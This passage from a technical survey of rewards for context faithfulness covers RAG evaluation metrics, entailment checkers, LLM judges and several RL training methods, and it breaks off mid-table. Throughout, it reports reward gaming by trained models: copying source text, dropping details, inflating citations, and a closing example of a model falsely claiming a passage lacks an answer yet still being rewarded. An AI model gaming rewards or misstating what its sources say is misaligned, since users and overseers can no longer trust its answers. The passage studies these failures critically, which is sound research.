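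Es and colleagues measure separately whether the answer responds to the question. A language model reads only the answer and writes $n$ questions that it might be answering. An embedding model turns each of these questions, and the original one, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The answer-relevance score is the average similarity between the generated questions $q_i$ and the original question $q$:

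$$AR=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{sim}(q,q_i)$$

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. This score doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. In the museum example, the wrong answer, "The museum closed in 1998", would probably lead the model to write the original question, "When did the museum close?" The correct answer, "It shut for repairs in 2015", would lead to a question in different words and probably a slightly lower score. Answer relevance alone could therefore rank the wrong answer above the correct one, as ROUGE did, so a developer needs to combine it with faithfulness.

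The numbers are also hard to interpret. Roychowdhury and colleagues tested a question-answering system on 715 questions about telecom standards. When the system had found the right passage, average answer relevance was 0.78 with one embedding model, 0.90 with another, and 0.55 with a version of the first that they had adapted to telecom text. The same language model wrote the answers each time. They concluded that answer relevance was relatively unreliable.

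The same experiment shows that we can learn little about an answer from its faithfulness when the context is wrong for the question. Roychowdhury and colleagues also computed factual correctness, an F1 score that compares the answer's statements with an expert's reference answer.

| Retrieved passage | Questions | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right one | 502 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
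| Wrong one | 213 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

When the system was given the wrong passage, that passage still supported most of what it wrote, but little of it matched the expert's answer. Experts judged about 74% of answers with a faithfulness score above 0.7 to be correct, compared with 87% of those with a factual correctness score above 0.7. Factual correctness is more informative, but it requires a reference answer for every question.

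### Entailment models and small support checkers

Prompting a large language model to check every claim takes many calls. *MiniCheck* cites an earlier test in which biographies of 110 to 150 words contained 26 to 41 claims each. Checking each claim against five documents took 130 to 205 calls per biography. If GRPO sampled eight such biographies for a prompt, scoring them would take 1,040 to 1,640 calls.

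Entailment models are an alternative that needs less compute. An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Developers use the context as the first text and the claim as the second. Only implication counts as support, because a claim the context never mentions is unsupported even if nothing contradicts it. The model outputs a number, usually between 0 and 1, and a claim passes if its number is above a threshold the developer picks, often 0.5.

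The usual training data for entailment models doesn't closely resemble this task. A sentence written by a language model may contain several claims, and the evidence for one claim may be spread over several sentences of a document. *MiniCheck* describes two ways to produce more suitable examples with GPT-4.

In one method, GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact in a claim. Together they imply the fact, but neither does alone. For example, "The museum was closed for a year" follows from "It closed in March 2015" and "It reopened in March 2016". GPT-4 then writes one document that includes both sentences and another that omits one of them. Only the first document supports the claim, but the two share most of their content, so a checker can't get both right by looking for shared words.

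The other method starts from real documents, so that the checker also learns from human writing. GPT-4 summarises part of a document in a sentence, and GPT-3.5 splits that sentence into facts. A program then deletes the document's sentences one at a time, and after each deletion GPT-4 labels which facts the remaining text still supports.

The resulting 14,000 examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset were enough to train a 770-million-parameter checker. *MiniCheck* reports that this checker matched GPT-4's accuracy at about one four-hundredth of the cost. AlignScore, an earlier checker with 355 million parameters, needed 4.7 million training examples, according to *FaithLens* (2025).

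MiniCheck gives a verdict on a whole sentence without splitting it into claims, and the paper found that splitting wasn't necessary for high accuracy. One unsupported fact is enough to fail the sentence, so the correct verdict on the airline summary is 0 instead of 0.75. If the model had written the four claims as four sentences, the supported share would be 0.75 again, so a reward computed this way would depend partly on how the model divides its claims into sentences.

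With several documents, a sentence passes if any one of them supports it. A sentence that correctly combines facts from two documents can therefore fail, unless the developer first joins the documents into one text.

### How often the checkers are right

*MiniCheck* also introduced LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. It now has eleven datasets and 29,320 test claims. Results are given as balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of supported claims that a checker accepts and the percentage of unsupported claims that it rejects, so a checker that accepts every claim scores 50%.

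The best checkers now score just under 80%. Hobbs and Hinson (*GauntletScore*, November 2026) listed the six published systems with the highest averages, which ranged from 77.8% to 79.5%. Their own system, which combines the verdicts of three models, scored 79.51%. They sell it, but they also released its prediction for every claim and say that its tiny lead is not statistically meaningful.

Hobbs and Hinson compared the combined system with each of its three components on a sample of 2,992 claims. Two components are commercial decision models, which answer a closed question with a probability instead of generating text. The third is a general-purpose frontier model, which they don't name.

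| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| Combined system | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The four models differ by barely two points in balanced accuracy, but they make different mistakes. Each decision model accepts about a third of unsupported claims. The frontier model accepts only a fifth, but it also rejects a fifth of supported claims.

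These error rates make comparisons between individual answers unreliable. Suppose a checker accepts 89% of supported claims and rejects 67% of unsupported ones, about the rates of decision model A on the full benchmark, and that its errors on different claims are independent. Of two four-claim answers, one is fully supported and has a true score of 1.0, while the other has one unsupported claim and a true score of 0.75. The checker would give them 0.89 and 0.75 on average. The better answer would score higher only about 55% of the time, tie 33% of the time, and score lower 12% of the time.

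When most claims are supported, many of the claims the checker rejects are supported too. In RAGTruth, the largest dataset in the benchmark, 15,102 claims are supported and 1,269 are not. Decision model A accepted 92.7% of the supported claims there and rejected 78.9% of the unsupported ones. By these figures, it rejected about 1,100 supported claims and 1,000 unsupported ones, so more than half of its rejections were wrong.

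Long summaries with one wrong detail are particularly hard to check. Of the benchmark's 57 unsupported summaries of CNN articles, decision model A caught 21 and the combined system caught 33. Hobbs and Hinson attribute much of the improvement to checking the summary one sentence at a time. However, AI agents did this error analysis, and no person verified it. If they are right, splitting matters more for a whole summary than it did for MiniCheck's single sentences. Identifying the kind of mistake in a claim is also hard, and *InFi-Check* (2026) reports that even GPT-5 struggles with it.

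Some apparent errors come from faults in the benchmark. *FaithLens* cites a review that found 9.1% of examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled in the original versions of LLM-AggreFact and another dataset, HoVer. On ExpertQA, one of the eleven datasets, all six leading systems scored between 59% and 61%, not far above guessing. Because the systems are so different, unclear labels are a plausible part of the explanation. The labels are also public, so any of the models could have seen them in training.

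### Asking a language model for a grade

An LLM judge can also grade an answer directly, without splitting it into claims. Es and colleagues compared this approach with their own on 50 questions about recent events, each based on a Wikipedia page. ChatGPT answered each question once with the page and once without it, and two annotators chose the more faithful answer. The claim-splitting method matched their choices 95% of the time. The match was 72% when ChatGPT graded each answer's faithfulness from 0 to 10, and 54% when it picked the more faithful of the two. For answer relevance, where one of the two answers was deliberately incomplete, the figures were 78%, 52% and 40% respectively.

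The faithfulness test was easy. *RAG-Zeval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated it and found that BLEU identified the right answer 86% of the time and ROUGE-L 90%. The Ragas method, now using GPT-4o, reached 94% with ties counted as half, or about two questions in 50 more than ROUGE-L. An answer written while consulting a page probably borrows the page's wording, so this test can't show whether a score measures support or only similar wording.

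Li and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter model to split and check claims, and it reached 99% on the same questions. They trained it on artificial answers generated with a setting that controlled how strongly the passage influenced each word. At one value of this setting, the passage has no influence, so the answer is like one written without it. The test's unfaithful answers were produced in exactly that way, which makes the 99% less impressive.

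Gehrmann ran a harder test on SEAHORSE, a collection of more than 100,000 human judgements of summaries in several languages. He gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other language models the human raters' instructions and asked them whether each summary was attributable to its article. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the raters' judgements.

| Score | Correlation with raters |
|---|---|
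| ROUGE-L | 0.13 |
| Entailment model | 0.43 |
| Prompted language models | 0.42 to 0.50 |
| Metric trained on SEAHORSE judgements | 0.59 |

The dedicated metric, an older multilingual model that other researchers had fine-tuned for this purpose, did better than every prompted model. But it was trained on judgements from the same collection, so it may have learned the raters' habits as well as how to recognise support. The comparison is also inexact, because Gehrmann could run the prompted models on only 7,793 of the 18,330 test examples and doesn't say whether the other correlations cover the same subset.

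Human disagreement limits how high any of these scores can go. SEAHORSE raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, and the prompted models matched the raters' verdicts between 70% and 74% of the time, so the best models agreed with a rater about as often as another rater would. The two reasoning models agreed with each other 89% of the time, which suggests that they rely on similar features of the text. Using one to check the other would therefore miss many of their shared mistakes. Gehrmann concludes that it remains unclear whether LLM judges have caught up with dedicated metrics at this task. The near tie between Hobbs and Hinson's frontier model and the specialised checkers is consistent with that.

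The bias of LLM judges towards longer answers also appears in this task. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) reports results on ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of answers to be judged against a context. A judge sees each pair in both orders and must choose correctly both times, so random guessing gives 25%. OpenAI's o1 scored 84.4% on pairs of question-answering responses that differed in faithfulness, but only 15.3%, well below chance, when the better response was the more concise one.

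### Reward models that neglect the context

A reward model trained on human preferences receives the whole prompt, so in principle it could learn to check an answer against the context. Its training doesn't force it to. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training maximises

$$\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. If the preferred answers in the training data are usually better written or more detailed, the model can do well by recognising those qualities in the answer alone.

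Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, found signs of this shortcut. They trained a reward model on a large set of conversations from Anthropic, then deleted growing portions of each conversation, starting from the beginning. The model picked the preferred reply 72.0% of the time with the full conversation, 68.5% with 90% of it deleted, and 61.8% with 97% deleted. They also edited some conversations so that a good reply no longer fitted, and the model still gave that reply a fairly high reward.

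The deletion experiment probably overstates the problem. The remaining 10% was the end of the conversation, where Dou and colleagues found that the information needed to judge a reply tends to appear. The "context" in their test was mostly dialogue, not retrieved passages. A model trained on preferences can learn to use a source text, as Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model did when it nearly always gave role-swapped summaries lower scores.

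Dou and colleagues changed the training objective to correct the neglect. A language model first marks the parts of the conversation that matter for judging the reply. The new objective then rewards the reward model for attending more to those parts, and penalises it for concentrating on just a few words within them. In their tests, summaries from a policy trained with the modified reward model won 62% of comparisons against those from a policy trained with a standard one, and lost 29%.

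Coman and colleagues changed the training data instead. They took questions and passages from a public search dataset, had several language models answer the questions, and used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to label the answers. In each training pair, the preferred answer addresses the question and is supported by the passages, while the rejected one fails at least one of these tests. In a tenth of the pairs, the passages don't contain the answer, and the preferred response is to say so.

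They trained reward models on 4,000 such pairs. The table compares the largest with Skywork, the best earlier reward model they tested, which was trained on 80,000 general pairs. These models score each answer separately, so guessing gives 50% here.

| What distinguishes the better answer | Skywork (27 billion parameters) | RAGferee (24 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers when the context allows it | 88.8% | 92.4% |
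| Refuses when the context is insufficient | 23.2% | 81.6% |
| Faithfulness, questions | 76.8% | 87.2% |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 61.2% | 75.6% |
| Completeness, questions | 64.4% | 65.6% |
| Completeness, summaries | 69.7% | 65.3% |
| Conciseness, questions | 43.5% | 76.5% |
| Conciseness, summaries | 49.6% | 57.0% |
| Overall | 59.7% | 75.2% |

The largest gain was on questions that can't be answered from the context. Skywork scored an unsupported answer higher than a correct refusal more than three quarters of the time, which would be harmful in a reward for faithfulness. Completeness hardly changed for questions and got slightly worse for summaries. This makes sense, because the rules for choosing pairs didn't include which of two supported answers covered more.

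To test whether the passages mattered, Coman and colleagues repeated the training without them. Overall accuracy fell to between 52% and 57% for their four models, close to guessing, so the models needed the passages as well as the preference labels to learn what made one answer better than the other. But the labels came from DeepSeek-V3, so a reward model trained this way could also learn that model's mistakes about what a passage supports.

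## Does rewarding support from the context make answers more faithful?

Rewarding support from the context made output more faithful in the best-tested case. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, rewarded a model for writing summaries that an entailment model accepted. Human raters found 57% of its summaries fully supported by the article, up from 27% before this training. The entailment model accepted 95%, up from 64%. It was far too lenient, but its 31-point improvement was close to the 30 points found by the raters. Later studies have tried quite different rewards and mostly report gains too, though few had people check the answers.

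### Rewarding summaries that follow from the article

Roit and colleagues used XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the reference summary is the article's opening sentence and the source is everything after it. These are the references in which Maynez and colleagues had found so many unsupported details. Roit's team first trained a model with 11 billion parameters to imitate them. They then continued with reinforcement learning, which needed no references, using the reward

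$$R(y)=(1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the article, $y$ the summary and $\pi_0$ the supervised model. The probability in the first term comes from an entailment model that also has 11 billion parameters. The second term is a KL penalty.

The weight $\alpha$ sets how far the policy may move from the supervised model to gain support. Suppose a change of wording raises the probability of entailment from 0.5 to 0.9, increasing its logarithm by 0.59. With $\alpha=0.1$, this gain outweighs the penalty until the policy makes the new wording about 200 times as probable as the supervised model did. With $\alpha=0.2$, the limit is about 10 times. Roit and colleagues trained one version with each value. The version with the stronger penalty also sampled less varied summaries during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate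 the effect of the penalty.

For each model, three raters judged 100 summaries by answering three yes-or-no questions: Does the article support everything in the summary? Does the summary capture the main idea? Is it concise? Q² is an automatic metric that uses question generation and answering to measure consistency. All figures except length are percentages or scores out of 100.

| Model | Entailment model | Q² | ROUGE-1 | Length in words | Supported (raters) | Main idea (raters) | Concise (raters) |
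|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 21.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 |
| Supervised, filtered data | 74.5 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha=0.2$ | 83.2 | 48.4 | 44.8 | 20.1 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha=0.1$ | 94.7 | 54.8 | 41.8 | 17.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 |
| Reference summaries | | | | | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 |

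The same model supplied both the reward and the scores in the entailment column, so that column is not independent evidence. Q² and the raters are independent of the model, and both show an improvement. The stated margin of error for the raters' figures is about five points. The true margin is probably wider, because three ratings of one summary are not three separate observations, but not wide enough to explain a gain of 29 points.

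ROUGE-1 fell as the summaries improved. We should expect this when the references are the least faithful summaries in the table, because a model that stops adding unsupported details overlaps less with references that contain them.

The row for filtered data shows how much reinforcement learning contributed. Roit and colleagues used the same entailment model to remove unsupported references from the training data, then repeated the supervised training on the remaining 60%. The raters' figure for support rose by only four points. Filtering gives the model better examples to imitate, but reinforcement learning also makes the model's own unsupported summaries less likely.

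By majority vote, the raters found 39 of the best model's 100 summaries unsupported. In 28 of these, the fault was a small addition such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary called a man the Irish ambassador although the article didn't give his job. The entailment model had accepted most of these summaries. Roit and colleagues suspect that it was drawing on facts learned in its own training, and they point out that the policy can't learn to avoid errors that the reward doesn't detect.

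### Shorter summaries with fewer details

The best model's summaries were 18% shorter than the supervised model's. Roit and colleagues tracked individual summaries during the training of the version with the stronger penalty. They examined 60 cases in which the entailment model's classification changed, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced a detail with something broader. For example, it changed a statement that two astronauts had "landed in Florida" to say that they had "returned to Earth". In 16 cases the policy had changed the main claim.

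Dropping a doubtful detail is often right, but we can't tell from the human ratings whether the summaries also lost useful details, because raters weren't asked whether anything was missing. For conciseness, raters were told to mark a summary down for any detail that wasn't central to the article, so removing details could only raise that score. A summary too vague to convey the main idea would score badly on the question about it, and the rise from 61.6% to 78.0% on that question suggests that such summaries were rare.

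With the same settings, a 220-million-parameter model shortened its summaries to half the length of the references, while the larger models' summaries stayed close to their original length. Roit and colleagues suggest that larger policies may be better at satisfying the reward and the KL penalty together. They also suggest that the penalty depends on the supervised model that training starts from, and a larger one may give a lower probability to summaries that contain too little.

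The gains were smaller where the summaries were already mostly faithful. On Reddit posts, the entailment model classified 94.1% of the supervised model's summaries as entailed, and 99.4% after reinforcement learning. Q² rose from 74.3 to 77.6. The OpenAI model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on human preferences scored 94.6% and 74.2 on the same two measures, about the same as the supervised model. This suggests that training on human preferences doesn't automatically improve faithfulness, but Roit and colleagues collected no human ratings for this comparison.

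### Recovering a short answer from a long one

An entailment reward requires a second large model, and the errors that model fails to detect limit what the policy can learn. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, avoided a separate checker by training on questions with known short answers. Their method, CANOE, starts from about 30,000 facts in Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples such as (Super Mario, country of origin, Japan). GPT-4o turns a triple into a question and a passage of roughly 150 words, and the last item in the triple is the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data.

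Si and colleagues made 10,000 questions in this way:

- 2,000 have an answer that the passage states directly.
- 2,000 require the model to combine between two and four facts.
- 1,000 come with several passages in random order, and only some are relevant.
- 5,000 have counterfactual passages, in which a false answer has replaced the true one.

If a counterfactual passage gives South Korea as Super Mario's country of origin, the correct answer for training is "South Korea". On this half of the data, the policy gets less reward if it ignores the passage and answers from memory.

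For each question, the policy writes its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. Fixed rules award up to three points. The accuracy reward gives one point if the short answer exactly matches the correct one, and the format reward gives one point if the three parts appear between the right markers.

The remaining point, the proxy reward, is for the long answer. The training program shows the model the question again, with the long answer in place of the passage. If the model produces the correct short answer, the long answer earns the point, because it must have contained the necessary information. GRPO adds the three points and computes one advantage for the whole response. Si and colleagues call this Dual-GRPO because each update trains the long and short answers together.

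Here is how the points would work out for four responses to the museum question, all of which earn the point for format.

| Long answer | Short answer | Accuracy | Proxy | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The museum closed for repairs in 2015." | 2015 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +0.90 |
| "The museum closed in 2015 after a fire." | 2015 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +0.90 |
| "The museum closed some years after it opened." | 2015 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −0.30 |
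| "The museum closed in 1998." | 1998 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.51 |

The reward does not penalise the invented fire, because a long answer passes if it contains the one fact that the question asked for, whatever else it contains. The question-answering rewards of 2019 had the same weakness. The short and long answers in a response also share a single advantage. If the group lacked the first two responses, the vague long answer in the third would have a positive advantage because its short answer is right.

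### Results on eleven tasks

Si and colleagues tested CANOE on eight short-answer datasets and three that require longer text. For the short-answer datasets, the table shows how often the response contained the correct answer. For the other three, it shows how often the support checker MiniCheck accepted every statement in the response. The starting model is the chat version of Meta's Llama-3-8B, and the supervised model was trained on the same 10,000 questions.

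| Test | Starting model | Supervised | CANOE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tests with false statements in the passages | 51.8 | 59.7 | 76.3 | 48.7 |
| FiQA, with true passages | 59.3 | 59.9 | 84.9 | 79.6 |
| Four tests with passages from a search system | 44.8 | 21.0 | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| Summaries (XSum) | 64.2 | 62.2 | 74.4 | 80.7 |
| Simplified text (WikiLarge) | 77.1 | 74.2 | 84.4 | 88.1 |
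| Long answers (CLAPNQ) | 58.5 | 55.3 | 64.9 | 70.3 |

CANOE improved on the starting model in every row. The gains of about six to ten points on summaries, simplified text and long answers are the most informative, because the training data contained no such tasks and the reward didn't use MiniCheck. Supervised training on the same questions slightly lowered all three scores, so the synthetic data alone can't explain the improvement.

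The paper's main result is that models with seven or eight billion parameters beat GPT-4o on average. That lead comes entirely from the first two rows, which most resemble the training data. FiQA and one of the three tests with false statements use the same method for choosing entities and relations as Si and colleagues' own questions. GPT-4o scored higher in the other four rows. In the first row, it also loses points whenever it gives the true answer instead of the passage's false one. Without any passage, it answered 96.3% of the questions in one of these tests correctly. Its low score of 47.5% with the false passages therefore reflects which source it relied on, and whether that is a fault depends on the application.

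Si and colleagues also report gains in exact matches, where the response must be the correct answer and nothing else, but these gains can be misleading. On FiQA, exact matches rose from 11.4% to 82.7%, but the starting model's responses already contained the right answer 59.3% of the time. Much of the increase came from the model learning to answer in a few words.

Si and colleagues compared Dual-GRPO with ordinary GRPO that rewarded only short answers. Both methods improved short answers, but ordinary GRPO made long ones much worse. When asked to summarise an article about comedy clubs, the model trained with ordinary GRPO replied "Comedy clubs". GPT-4o's rating of long-text quality fell from 64.3 to 23.5 with ordinary GRPO and rose to 79.7 with Dual-GRPO. The researchers did not report a MiniCheck score for ordinary GRPO because fragments like "Comedy clubs" make the score invalid.

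This comparison doesn't show that the proxy reward was responsible, because ordinary GRPO lacked that reward but also used a different prompt from Dual-GRPO. Asking for a full-sentence answer before the short one might have been enough to preserve the model's ability to write. A run with both answers but no proxy reward would settle the question, but Si and colleagues don't report one.

Three PhD students compared 90 of the CANOE model's long answers with the starting model's, choosing a winner or a tie for readability, faithfulness, helpfulness and naturalness. Si and colleagues report that the comparison supported their method. This is useful confirmation of the MiniCheck results, but the sample was small, with only 30 examples for each kind of task.

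### Rewarding dependence on the passage

CANOE measures whether a fact from the passage reaches the answer. *CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's own probabilities to measure how much the passage influenced the answer. If the policy gives an answer a much higher probability with the passage than without it, it probably took the answer from the passage.

Their method needs questions that come with several documents and labels marking which ones support the correct answer. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $q$ with documents $D$, the training program first adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens:

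$$S(y\mid D)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},q,D)$$

It then removes one supporting document at a time, repeats the calculation, and keeps the lowest total, $S^-$. The difference $E=S-S^-$ shows how much the answer depends on the most important document. The reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}E/\sqrt T & E>1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the answer is "The museum closed in 2015" and one document supports it. With each word counted as one token, invented log-probabilities might look like this:

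| | The | museum | closed | in | 2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the document | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Without it | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −3.7 | −4.6 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

The document makes this answer $e^{4.0}$ (about 55) times as probable, and the reward is $4.0/\sqrt5=1.79$. The date contributes 90% of the reward, whereas under ROUGE-1 the date counted no more than "the".

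However, the reward measures how much an answer depends on the document, not whether the document supports it. If the model had already known the date and given it a log-probability of −0.2 without the document, the difference would be 0.5 and the same correct, supported answer would get no reward. A wrong answer can also be rewarded. The document mentions 1998 as the opening date, which might raise that number's log-probability from −3.7 to −2.0. "The museum closed in 1998" would then have a difference of 2.1 and a reward of 0.94.

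Tan and colleagues therefore also tried a combined reward. They rescaled the contrast reward so that the lowest value among the sampled answers became 0 and the highest became 1, then multiplied it by a correctness reward, which is 1 if the answer contains the reference answer and 0 if not. Wrong answers get no reward under this scheme, but a correct answer also gets none if it has the lowest contrast reward of all the sampled answers, because the rescaling sets that value to 0.

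### The problem of length

The square root in the formula is a compromise. Without a length correction, the policy learned to write long, repetitive answers that ran up to the limit. Dividing by $T$ stopped this but also slowed learning and kept answers at their original length. With $\sqrt T$, answers got longer at first and then settled.

A short calculation shows what incentive remains. Adding a token that contributes $\delta$ to the difference changes the reward from $E/\sqrt T$ to $(E+\delta)/\sqrt{T+1}$. For all but very short answers, this is an increase whenever

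$$\delta>\frac{E}{2T}$$

A token is therefore worth adding if it contributes more than about half of the answer's average. In the museum example, the exact threshold is 0.38. The rule resembles the one for extra words under ROUGE-L.

Repeating a phrase gradually stops adding to the reward, because a model can predict the phrase from its first occurrence in the answer, even without the document. Tan and colleagues observed that repeated mentions of a document added less reward than the first. They attribute this to the square root, but the square root scales all tokens in an answer equally, so the decline must come from the probabilities.

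Tan and colleagues also found high rewards for document numbers, as in "Doc 2", which are hard to guess when the document is missing. A model could therefore increase its reward by citing documents more often without relying on them any more. During training, answers kept getting less probable without the key document, while their probability with all the documents soon levelled off. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning to rely on the documents, but more frequent citations could also have contributed to the trend.

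### With and without a correctness reward

To see whether the answers themselves improved, Tan and colleagues compared several rewards on seven tests. They used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, each with and without a reasoning step before the answer. In the table, the first number in each cell is average accuracy over all seven tests. The second is accuracy on one of them, PRGB, which is the best test of faithfulness in the set because it uses placeholders to prevent the model from answering from memory.

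| Reward | 8B, reasoning | 8B, direct | 30B, reasoning | 30B, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised) | 81.6 / 84.7 | 72.0 / 74.1 | 80.3 / 84.5 | 77.6 / 73.8 |
| Correctness | 83.6 / 86.7 | 77.0 / 76.6 | 83.1 / 85.9 | 80.0 / 76.7 |
| Contrast | 83.8 / 88.1 | 79.7 / 76.6 | 85.0 / 89.5 | 82.3 / 78.7 |
| Contrast × correctness | 85.0 / 89.4 | 80.4 / 77.6 | 84.9 / 88.9 | 83.1 / 79.3 |

The contrast reward did at least as well as the correctness reward in every column, although it never used the reference answer. The paper's text describes a margin of more than three points on PRGB in every comparison, but the leads over the correctness reward are 1.4, 0, 3.6 and 2.0 points. For the 8B model without reasoning, nearly all of the 2.7-point lead in average accuracy comes from one biomedical test, and the lead on the other six averages 0.2 points.

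Combining the two rewards usually worked best. It beat the correctness reward alone by 1.0 to 3.0 points on PRGB and by 1.4 to 3.4 points on average. The table gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

These tests compare answers with known correct ones, so they are independent of the contrast reward. They are less independent of the team, which also created PRGB and the collection that supplied the other six tests. The training questions came from two datasets in that collection. No human evaluators judged the answers, and accuracy on short-answer questions doesn't show whether a longer response also contains unsupported claims.

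Unlike Roit and colleagues, Tan and colleagues had to leave out the KL penalty. Training collapsed within 20 steps at all four coefficients they tried, from 0.01 to 0.05, with falling rewards and garbled or repetitive text. Their explanation is that the reward encourages the policy to change its probabilities while the penalty discourages this. But that is true of any reward combined with a KL penalty, so it doesn't explain why this combination failed when CANOE trained successfully with a coefficient of 0.04. For now, the contrast reward has to be used without the KL penalty, the usual guard against overoptimisation.

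### Mixing support with other goals

Developers usually want more from an answer than support from the context, and two further studies combined a context-based reward with other scores. Neither study had people judge the trained model's output, and both relied heavily on the metrics used in the reward to evaluate it.

*Blending Reward Functions via Few Expert Demonstrations* (2023) trained a small model to answer conversational questions from a given text. The reward was a weighted sum of two similarity scores, BLEU against a reference reply and BERTScore against the text. An expert compared 25 pairs of replies for each of two datasets, and the team chose the weight that best matched the expert's choices. The match was poor, with correlations of 0.23 and 0.29. With only 25 comparisons per dataset, neither is clearly different from zero.

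The results depended on how much of the text was irrelevant. In MultiDoc2Dial, where the texts average 106 tokens and much of each is irrelevant to the question, BLEU rose from 25.4 to 31.2 and similarity to the text hardly changed. In FaithDial, where the texts average 27 tokens and contain little except the answer, the word-overlap F1 between reply and text rose from 75.5 to 94.7, while BLEU fell from 13.7 to 12.8. The model had learned to copy the text. When a user said they wanted to learn about accounting, it repeated a 30-word definition almost word for word, although the reference reply used only the opening phrase. BERTScore measures similarity and is highest for an exact copy, so this increase in "faithfulness" is little evidence that the replies got better.

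Taechoyotin and Acuna (2026), in *REM-CTX*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write peer reviews of scientific papers. Besides the paper, the model received descriptions of its figures and notes on how novel the work was, both written by language models. The reward combined nine scores for the quality of the review with one for correct use of the figure descriptions and one for correct use of the novelty notes. For each of the last two, a classifier finds the sentences in the review that concern figures or novelty and estimates which of them agree with the supplied material:

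$$\text{correspondence}=\frac{\text{relevant sentences that agree}}{\text{relevant sentences}}$$

A review with no relevant sentences scores zero, and one relevant sentence that agrees with the material is enough for the full score. The reward therefore encourages the model to mention the material but gives no extra credit for using more of it.

The trained model had the highest overall quality score of the seven systems tested, but that score was part of its reward, and most of the other systems were prompted models not trained on it. The evidence that the new rewards worked is weak. The score for using figure descriptions was 0.60 with both rewards and 0.54 with neither, but the score for using the novelty notes was slightly lower with both (0.56) than with neither (0.58). The paper is also unclear about whether these versions were separate training runs or one model with parts of its input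 removed.

Criticism was the only quality score that fell during training, and it tended to fall as agreement with the novelty notes rose. Taechoyotin and Acuna interpret this as a trade-off between the two. The reward gives the notes precedence, so a review would have lost points for correctly disputing a mistaken note.

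## Does rewarding the correct final answer make a model use its sources?

A search agent is a language model that writes its own search queries, reads the retrieved passages, and then answers. Developers often train search agents with a reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matches a short reference and 0 otherwise, which is simpler than a support score.

Exact match is the strictest overlap metric, because an answer that shares only some of the reference's words scores 0. It avoids the worst problem with ROUGE, since the reference contains only the requested fact. In the museum example the reference would be "2015", so the answer "1998" scores 0, whereas "The museum closed in 1998" scored 0.80 on ROUGE-1. But the correct sentence "The museum closed in 2015" also scores 0 on exact match. The prompt therefore includes an instruction to put a short answer between markers, and the scoring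 program compares only that part with the reference.

### What exact match teaches a search agent

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters in this way. The model reasons, writes a query, receives three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and repeats this until it answers or reaches a limit. The training update skips the tokens in the retrieved passages because the model didn't write them. When the update included those tokens, the 7B model's average accuracy was 34.3% instead of 43.1%.

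The reward is popular partly because it needs no demonstrations. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) notes that earlier methods often relied on high-quality examples of searching, which are hard to collect in large numbers. *ReSearch* (2025), a similar agent, was trained with GRPO without any examples of reasoning steps. Jin and colleagues avoided a learned reward model because they considered large-scale reinforcement learning too sensitive to the form of the reward, and because a second model would have added computation and complexity.

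Rewarding exact match taught the model to use its sources. The 7B agent averaged 43.1% accuracy over seven question sets, five of which supplied no training data. The same model reached only 27.6% after reinforcement learning on the same questions without a search engine. Both versions could learn to give short answers, so most of the 15.5-point difference must come from the retrieved passages. The agent also searched more often as training went on.

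But the 27.6% shows that a model can earn much of the reward without any passages. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the version without search scored 53.9%, compared with 63.8% for the search agent. Without search, the model must recall some answers from memory, and it probably guesses others, because questions that compare two things can often be guessed correctly.

Suppose GRPO samples four responses to the museum question:

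| How the model gets to its answer | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the closing date in the passage | 2015 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Ignores the passage and remembers the date | 2015 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Claims that the passage gives no closing date, then guesses | 2015 | 1 | +0.58 |
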